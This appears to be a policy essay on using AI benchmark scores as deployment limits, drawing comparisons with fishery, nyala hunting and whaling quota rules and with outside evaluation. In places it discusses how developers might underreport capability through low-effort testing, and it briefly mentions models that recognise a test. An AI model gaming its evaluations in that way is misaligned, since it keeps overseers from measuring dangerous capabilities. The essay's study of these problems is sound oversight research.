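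Independent testers depend on developers in other ways too. When Epoch tested Grok 4 on Tier 4 in 2025, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch's scoring generally counted those as wrong. The model scored 2%. Refusals can affect scores even more. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing company Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The first score measures two models combined, and the second measures a product with its safeguards on. To measure what Fable 5 itself can do, a tester would need a version that doesn't refuse, and only Anthropic can supply one.

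Testers can also keep writing new questions. LiveCodeBench does this for programming, and First Proof does it for mathematics, using problems that researchers have solved in their own work but not yet published. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes First Proof's second round, in which thirty referees judged 39 proofs from four AI systems, with two or three referees for each proof. At least one proof passed for 7 of the 10 problems. Testing each new system adds work for referees. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that graders for a test of this kind met at Harvard for two days and found some answers borderline. With only ten problems, one borderline judgement can change a score by ten percentage points.

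New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so testers can run an older model on both sets to compare their difficulty. If the older model scores 50% on last year's questions and 40% on this year's, a new model that scores 48% this year is probably stronger, although it would still be within a fixed deployment limit of 50%. This comparison works only if the older model is still available and the new questions haven't entered its training data.

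### Problems that nobody has solved

Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark contains 68 conjectures from the list of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. All were unsolved in August 2026, so there were no answers for a model to memorise. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so the benchmark needs no referees or answer key. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. An early version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68, and the other four models resolved none.

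Astra can score 3% or 7%, depending on how much someone is willing to spend. Adamczewski and Bloom at first calculated Astra's costs using an older model's prices, so the actual limit was $572 per problem. Astra resolved a third conjecture for $405, but they excluded that result from the score. Further attempts with larger budgets and other settings raised the total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

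Each solved conjecture also becomes less useful for testing, because the proof may enter the training data of later models. Testers can drop the solved conjectures and compare models on the others, but the set shrinks. The test can also miss a correct argument if the model fails to write it in Lean. Other collections of unsolved problems have worse flaws. Adamczewski and Bloom report that 10–40% of the problems in Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems, which relies on purpose-built checking programs, may have no solution of the required kind. In July 2026, two problems were removed from it because their checking programs might have missed correct answers.

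Tests made of unsolved problems may be too hard to use for a deployment limit. A model that can't settle a famous conjecture may still be able to do everything an ordinary laboratory scientist can, and a limit on biological capability would apply long before a model could solve open research problems. A responsible tester also wouldn't set unsolved problems in weapon design, because a correct answer would itself be dangerous.

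### Whether fixed tests can still rule anything out

In early 2026, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity argued that fixed benchmarks were becoming less able to set an upper bound on what a model can do. To rule out a capability, developers need tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at more than 80% of METR's long software tasks. Its estimated 50% time horizon was 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% range was 60 hours. METR couldn't bring that upper end down because the model failed too few of its tasks.

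Harder tasks would help, but they are expensive because people must first complete them to establish how long they take. Having two specialists complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work, which the researcher estimated would cost over a million dollars, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. By the time a benchmark is ready, new models may already have saturated it. The researcher expected that, at the current rate of progress, no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier would rule out dangerous capabilities in leading models by mid-2027.

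In reply to the argument, one reader suggested testing models on unsolved problems and giving each new batch to several generations of models at once, which would show progress without the risk of leaked answers. Another objected that proving theorems is a search through a fairly simple space, like chess, and that success at it is weak evidence that AI can do everything else people do. A reader also pointed out that ordinary benchmarks are still possible and have only become expensive. Others proposed simulated businesses or games with no maximum score, or trials on real work that someone needs done anyway.

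The point about expense is right as far as money goes, since a million dollars is little compared with the cost of training a leading model. Twenty specialists could do 3,200 hours of work in four weeks, but finding twenty people with the right skills and writing 50 sound tasks for them is probably harder than funding the work, as the faults in SWE-bench Pro suggest. A test without a ceiling can keep ranking models indefinitely, but someone still has to decide which score in a simulated business corresponds to a dangerous ability.

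The replies don't refute the researcher's deeper point. All of these methods are ways to look for evidence that models are still safe, but if models do acquire dangerous capabilities, an accurate test will show it. Better measurement then can't reassure the developer. A regulator wouldn't consider this a failure of the metric, because the limit is meant for models with dangerous capabilities.

### The old pressure on a new number

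None of these cases shows that a deployment limit made a replacement test less reliable. SWE-bench Pro was faulty when OpenAI adopted it, and FrontierMath's hardest tier became too easy mainly because models improved. Theory still suggests that a new metric will come under the same pressure as the old one. If a developer could get under a 50% threshold by testing at low effort, it can do the same with corrected, private or new questions. Replacing the questions removes leaks and wrong answers but leaves the developer's motive to try less hard. Giving the test to an outsider with full access to the model would remove that motive, as using a survey ship does when measuring fish stocks.

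Replacing a metric often also makes trends hard to follow. In November 2025, Epoch gave models ten times as much text to work with on FrontierMath because they were increasingly running out, and reran only some recent models under the new conditions. In January it adjusted scores after finding faults in two Tier 4 problems, and the large correction followed in June. A chart of Tier 4 scores from 2025 to September 2026 would therefore mix results from several tests, the same problem as with xAI's "MASK-Rectified".

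Each replacement also lets whoever makes the rule choose which version of the test to use. A developer with several defensible versions could adopt the one that gives the lowest score, much as it could report the lowest of several runs, and it could give a respectable technical reason for doing so.

When a test is corrected, its threshold also needs a new value. If the correction raises most scores by 20 points, leaving the limit at 50% makes it much stricter, but raising it to 70% could exempt a model whose score rose by only 10. No conversion is right for every model, so a developer that sets its own limits can look for one that suits its next release. Requiring the developer to publish the new test and threshold before running that model on the test would make this much harder.

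## Changing the use: margins, judgement, tested rules and outside review

A regulator can also keep an imperfect metric and change what happens when it reaches a certain value. The metric stays just as inaccurate, but its errors may do less harm.

### A margin for error

The simplest change is to start restrictions at a score below the level where models become dangerous. Suppose that level is a true ability of 50, and that scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3. The table compares a dangerous model with a true ability of 52 and a harmless one with a true ability of 46. It shows how often the dangerous model goes unrestricted and how often the harmless one is restricted under three cut-offs. In the last column, the developer has tested the dangerous model at low effort, which lowers its score by 5.5 points, about as much as Claude Opus 4.7's score dropped.

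| Restrictions begin at | Dangerous model cleared | Harmless model restricted | Dangerous model cleared after a low-effort test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 9% | 88% |
| 47 | 5% | 37% | 57% |
| 44 | 0.4% | 75% | 20% |

A margin of 3 points prevents four-fifths of the wrongful clearances but makes needless restrictions four times as common. If dangerous and harmless models are equally common, this margin is worthwhile when clearing a dangerous model does at least 1.4 times as much harm as restricting a harmless one. Widening the margin to 6 points is worthwhile only if that ratio is at least about 8.6. The ratio is probably much higher for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, which would justify a wide margin.

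The last column shows that a regulator who chose a 3-point margin to cover honest error would still clear the dangerous model more than half the time if the developer tested it half-heartedly. The margin also gives more developers a reason to test half-heartedly, including one whose model scores 48.

An early-warning threshold is set below the limit to leave time to build safeguards before a model reaches it. Suppose a model in development gains 1 point of ability a month, the developer tests it every three months, and safeguards take four months to build. The model could be just below the warning level at one test, gain 3 points by the next, and gain 4 more while the safeguards are being built. The warning level therefore has to be 7 points below the limit, plus an allowance for measurement error. Monthly tests would reduce the 7 points to 5.

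Few developers promise regular tests. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' safety policies against 65 criteria. Seven of the twelve developers scored 10% or less on how often they commit to testing. Naver, a South Korean internet company, did well because it tests every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold.

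### Restricting when in doubt

A rule can also restrict a model unless the developer shows that it lacks the dangerous capability. OpenAI has treated models as "High" risk when it could not rule that level out. It reasoned similarly about the "Critical" level in August 2026, when it paused some work with Astra.

Requiring a margin gives developers a reason to test more. Suppose a developer must be 95% confident that a model's true ability is below 50. If the standard deviation between runs is 3, a single run must score below about 45. Averaging four independent runs halves the error, so an average below about 47.5 is enough. More testing therefore makes it easier to clear a harmless model. Under a plain limit of 50, a developer with one score below the limit has no reason to run the test again.

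However, if testers make little effort, four runs give a precise estimate of a score that understates what the model can do. The rule works only if it also specifies how hard the testers must try, or if someone other than the developer decides whether the evidence is good enough. The rule also becomes less selective as models improve. If existing tests can't rule out a capability in any leading model, every leading model gets the same classification, however much they differ.

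### Leaving close cases to people

British nuclear regulation sets two limits on the risk of death to a member of the public. According to Koessler and colleagues, a risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Participants in the expert survey by Schuett and colleagues moderately agreed (0.90 on the scale from −2 to 2) that AI developers whose risks fall between two such limits should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

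A benchmark could work the same way. Suppose a regulator clears models that score below 44, restricts those that score 53 or more, and sends the rest to reviewers. The dangerous model from the earlier example goes to review 63% of the time and the harmless one 74% of the time, so the outcome depends mostly on the reviewers.

| Rule | Dangerous model cleared | Harmless model restricted |
|---|---|---|
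| Restrict from 50 | 25% | 9% |
| Restrict from 47 | 5% | 37% |
| Review between 44 and 53, with reviewers wrong in 1 case out of 10 | 7% | 8% |
| Review between 44 and 53, with reviewers who clear half of the dangerous models and all the harmless ones | 32% | 1% |

Good reviewers restrict nearly as many dangerous models as the 3-point margin does, and far fewer harmless ones. Reviewers who lean towards release restrict fewer dangerous models than a plain limit of 50 does.

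The case for judgement is that people can use evidence that a score leaves out, as METR did when its time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol conflicted. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies let risk estimates inform their decisions without determining them, partly because a limit on the estimates may encourage artificially low ones. Experts were evenly split (average score 0.00) on whether to avoid a strict rule such as "if an AI system exceeds a risk threshold, it may not be deployed". They were also lukewarm about requiring thresholds to be numbers or numerical ranges (0.62).

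The same experts strongly agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56, the highest score in the survey) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). These answers are hard to reconcile with leaving decisions to a company's own judgement, because outsiders can't easily check whether executives weighed the evidence fairly, as they can check whether a score of 53 is above a limit of 50.

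Stelling and colleagues found that most policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to describe when a company would pause development. One threshold in Google DeepMind's policy used to be substantially accelerating AI research, "e.g. 2x" the pace of 2020–2024. The next version compares the pace with "historical rates" and gives no multiple. Outsiders could have argued about whether a model that made research 1.8 times as fast was close to the old threshold, but they would have little basis for that argument under the new one. xAI similarly replaced its numerical limits with an overall judgement.

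Some policies also judge risk by comparison with competitors. In one version of its policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic's own model would then add little risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk publicly if it did so. If several developers follow such a rule, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

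The policies scored between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power and which several of the assessors had helped to write. A policy that combined the best practice from each of the twelve companies would score only 54%. The assessment covers companies' written policies, which may be stricter or looser than what they do.

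In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy around risk reports and dropped its unilateral pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Stelling and colleagues note in an updated version of their assessment that the company explained its reasons at length. xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened parts of their policies without a clear justification.

Under Anthropic's rewrite, a high score no longer forces a pause, so the company has less reason to want a low one and may test more honestly. But the score also provides less protection, because a bad result no longer determines what the company must do. Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 had already shown how informal the evidence can become once tests no longer rule out a capability.

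### Simulating a quota rule

Fishery scientists have a way to allow for uncertainty without leaving every hard case to judgement. In management strategy evaluation, they agree on the whole rule in advance and test it on a simulated population. Cusack, Duthie and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating conflict, lobbying, and compliance*, describe the usual steps:

1. A population model produces the true number of animals in a given year.
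2. A monitoring model turns it into an estimate, with realistic errors.
3. A management model applies the rule to the estimate and sets a quota.
4. A harvest model determines how many animals people actually take, which may be more than the quota.

The remaining animals breed, and the cycle starts again. Scientists repeat the simulation many times and compare the rules on several goals. *Improvement of fishery-management advice through simulation testing of harvest algorithms* lists conservation, a reasonable catch and stable limits as goals. Scientists know the true number of animals in the simulation, so they can see exactly how wrong each rule was, which they can't do with a real stock.

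*Incentivizing Monitoring and Compliance in Trophy Hunting* (Bunnefeld, Edwards and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to the mountain nyala, an endangered antelope found only in Ethiopia. Just under 4,000 remained. The Ethiopian government sets a hunting quota based on its counts, and safari companies sell the hunts.

The simulated hunting area starts with 839 nyala. Nobody had measured nyala survival rates, so the model uses those of greater kudu, a related antelope of similar size. Each year poachers take a fixed share of animals of all ages, while the companies shoot exactly as many old males as the quota allows. The government doesn't know how much poaching there is, and its count has a typical error of 15%. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of 50 years each and analysed the last ten years of each one. With 7.5% poaching and a quota of 10, the herd settled at 889, close to the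 estimate for the real herd, so they treated this as the current situation.

They compared three rules:

- A constant quota is always 10 old males.
- A proportional quota is 1.2% of the latest estimate of the herd, which is also 10 at the start.
- An adaptive quota takes the average of past quotas and adjusts it to the trend in the counts over several years.

When the typical counting error was 20%, the proportional quota changed by more than 5 animals from year to year, and the adaptive quota by about 1. One bad count can change a proportional quota a lot but has little effect on a ten-year trend. The average quotas were similar, but the herd was about 16% larger under the adaptive rule. However, the adaptive rule was slower to exploit good conditions. With poaching at only 1%, it allowed about 10 fewer trophies a year than the proportional rule. The constant quota never fluctuated, but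 it couldn't rise when the herd grew.

Poaching mattered more than the choice of rule. When poaching fell from 7.5% to 5%, both the herd and the adaptive quota more than doubled. At 10% poaching, the herd almost died out under all three rules. A cautious formula can smooth out random errors in a count, but it can't make up for heavy losses that the government doesn't know about.

Bunnefeld and colleagues use these results to explain who should pay for what. Safari companies want large, steady quotas, so they benefit from funding patrols against poachers. The government has reason to keep the counting error below 15%, because larger errors make quotas vary too much for companies to plan. Companies do pay for patrols in some areas, and nyala are 3.7 times as dense where scouts patrol, although those areas may differ in other ways. But the simulation doesn't model companies' decisions, because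 the researchers varied poaching and counting error themselves and assumed that companies always obey the quota.

### A cautious formula for whales

The International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, has put a quota rule through much longer tests. According to the Norwegian Computing Center's *Documentation of CLA*, the Commission's Scientific Committee tested several procedures on simulated whale populations, and in 1991 the Committee chose one proposed by a scientist named Cooke. The rule, known as the catch limit algorithm, uses only past catches and survey estimates. Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2006), in *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm*, set out how it works. If the true values were known, the catch limit would be

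L = 3μ(D − 0.54)P

where P is the present number of whales, D is that number as a share of the original stock, and μ measures how productive the stock is. If D is 0.54 or less, the limit is zero.

For a stock that originally had 100,000 whales, with μ at 0.02, the catch limit is 1,248 whales when 80,000 remain and 216 when 60,000 remain. This 25% fall in the stock therefore cuts the limit by 83%, and whaling stops when 54,000 remain. A quota proportional to the stock would fall by only 25%, and one based on a hyperstable catch rate by even less.

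Nobody knows the true values, so the algorithm considers a range of them and gives more weight to those that fit the surveys. This produces a range of possible limits, and the quota is a chosen percentile of that range. The algorithm treats the surveys' standard errors as four times their reported size, so one encouraging survey can't raise the quota much. If the surveys contained no information, D would be equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and there would be a 54% chance that the right limit was zero. The quota would therefore be zero at the 52nd percentile, a setting used in some of the trials. Whalers need good surveys to get a quota at all, which gives them the same kind of incentive that developers have under a rule that restricts AI models when in doubt.

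The trials cover many possible problems. In some, survey estimates are always 50% too high, or whalers took twice as many whales in the past as they reported. In others, disasters halve the population every 50 years on average, or the number of whales the sea can support halves over a century. A rule that performs acceptably in all of these trials doesn't depend on scientists knowing which one is true.

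An independent panel reviewed the algorithm for the American government in 1993. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Whaling* (1994) reports that the panel considered the testing method valid and the rule robust and conservative in the trials so far, but wanted a wider range of trials before it had full confidence. The panel thought the rule could safely be used for a short period, followed by a thorough review. The Service thought the Commission could adopt the procedure in principle but should not calculate quotas until the extra trials were complete.

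The trials were also limited in scope. Martien, Gregovich and Punt, in *Defining the appropriate 'Unit-To-Conserve' under the International Whaling Commission's Revised Management Procedure*, point out that most of the original ones covered a single population or two populations with no continuing movement between them. The original 100-year horizon was also too short to show how little the algorithm's settings differed in their long-term effect on stocks. Three settings that left stocks at 60%, 66% and 72% of capacity after 100 years left them at 73%, 74% and 76% after 300 years. Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2008), in *A note on tuning the Catch Limit Algorithm for commercial baleen whaling*, therefore proposed a 300-year horizon.

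Hammond and Donovan report that the Commission adopted the wider procedure in 1994, after eight years of development, but had not yet put it into practice when they wrote. Norway uses the algorithm for its minke whaling. A tested formula can still leave room for discretion because someone has to choose the setting. A country that sets its own quotas can choose the setting that allows the largest catch.

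### Limiting days instead of animals

A regulator can also change what the limit restricts. Scientist Live's *Setting time limits for hunting and fishing* reports on a 2010 study by the ecologist John Fryxell and colleagues, which recommends limiting the days people may hunt or fish rather than the number of animals they may take. When animals become scarce, hunters with a fixed quota can work harder until they fill it, while hunters with a fixed number of days take fewer animals.

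Suppose a herd of 1,000 deer supports a quota of 100, and hunters need 500 days to fill it. If disease halves both the herd and the number of deer hunters take per day, they can still fill the quota by hunting for 1,000 days, but that removes 20% of the herd instead of 10%. If the rule instead limits hunting to 500 days, they take 50 deer, which is still 10% of the herd, and nobody has to recount the herd to adjust the limit.

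This works only if daily success falls along with the herd. In the earlier example of hyperstability, with β at 0.65, hunters would take about 64 deer in the 500 days, or 13% of the herd. If animals bunch together as the northern cod did, daily success may not fall at all, and the limit on days protects them no better than the old quota. Better equipment also weakens the limit, because hunters can take more in a day.

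Fryxell's team compared its model with 20 years of data on three deer and moose populations. Inside Science's *The Unintended Effect Of Hunting Regulations* (2010) describes another part of the model, in which successful hunters encourage their friends to take up hunting. The number of hunters can then peak just as the animals decline, and slow changes in regulation make the swings worse. Ray Hilborn, an ecologist who was not involved, told the outlet that a key factor is "how quickly the regulators respond". The comparisons with population data support the model's explanation of the swings, but they did not test time limits in practice.

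An AI developer could apply the same idea by limiting how many people can use a new model at first. If the tests missed a dangerous capability, fewer people could exploit it before the developer noticed. This doesn't help much when a single user could cause a catastrophe.

### Whether anyone has tested an AI rule this way

No AI developer appears to have tested a deployment limit by simulation, the way whaling scientists tested theirs. Stelling and colleagues found that no developer had even shown in advance that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the remaining risk at a level it considered acceptable.

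Copying the existing simulations would also leave out the most important problem here, which is that people may distort a measurement because a limit depends on it. In Cusack and colleagues' model, people can break the rules and lobby managers, but the managers always know the true number of animals. The study found that lobbying for a hunting ban can offset a little illegal hunting but raises the risk of extinction when illegal hunting is common. In the nyala model, the count is uncertain, but the companies follow the rules. The whaling trials include biased surveys, but the bias doesn't grow when a quota becomes stricter.

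A test of an AI rule would need:

- simulated models with known abilities that increase over time
- a benchmark with random error, leaked questions, a ceiling, and some models that recognise the test
- developers who decide how hard to test and which results to report, depending on what a restriction would cost them
- a complete rule, including who runs the test and what follows from each result
- counts of dangerous models cleared, harmless models restricted and months of delay

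If half of all developers tested at low effort, a cut-off of 47 would clear the dangerous model from the earlier table 31% of the time instead of 5%. An outside tester who always used full effort would bring that rate back to 5% without a wider margin.

The hardest part is finding realistic values for how developers behave. The randomised experiment with teams of testers described earlier would supply some of these values. Until someone runs it, researchers could do what the whaling scientists did and look for a rule that works acceptably under many assumptions. The whaling scientists had eight years, but AI developers replace their models within months, so the simulation would have to test a rule for making decisions about new models rather than a threshold for one model.

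### Letting outsiders in

Experts in the Oxford survey preferred accredited third parties (score 1.28) to state actors (0.89) and AI companies (0.79) for checking whether a model has exceeded a threshold.

In September 2026, AI developers promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. An embedded evaluator could see every run, including those the company would not have reported, and could ask for more effort when the company seemed to be putting too little into a test. Whether evaluators do this depends on their access, who pays them, and whether they can publish without permission. When Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve developers, none had committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Anthropic had promised outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether it followed its own procedures. Reviewers could confirm that the company had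 completed every required test but miss that the tests were too easy.

OpenAI has also proposed safety cases for training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Stelling and colleagues distinguish arguments that a model lacks a dangerous capability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has one, and that it is unlikely to attempt harm. Only the first depends on a low capability score. A developer that accepts its model is dangerous and relies on safeguards has no reason to hide what the model can do, but has a reason to make the safeguards look better than they are. A safety case made before a training run also has to rely on forecasts and earlier models, because there is no finished model to test.

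Experts gave moderate support (0.97) to requiring a safety case when a model exceeds a capability threshold. A safety case shows reviewers which assumptions the developer relies on, so they can ask for evidence on the weakest ones. But the developer writes the safety case and chooses most of the evidence. Reviewers who can't run their own tests can check whether the conclusion follows from a score of 47, but not whether the model could have scored 53.
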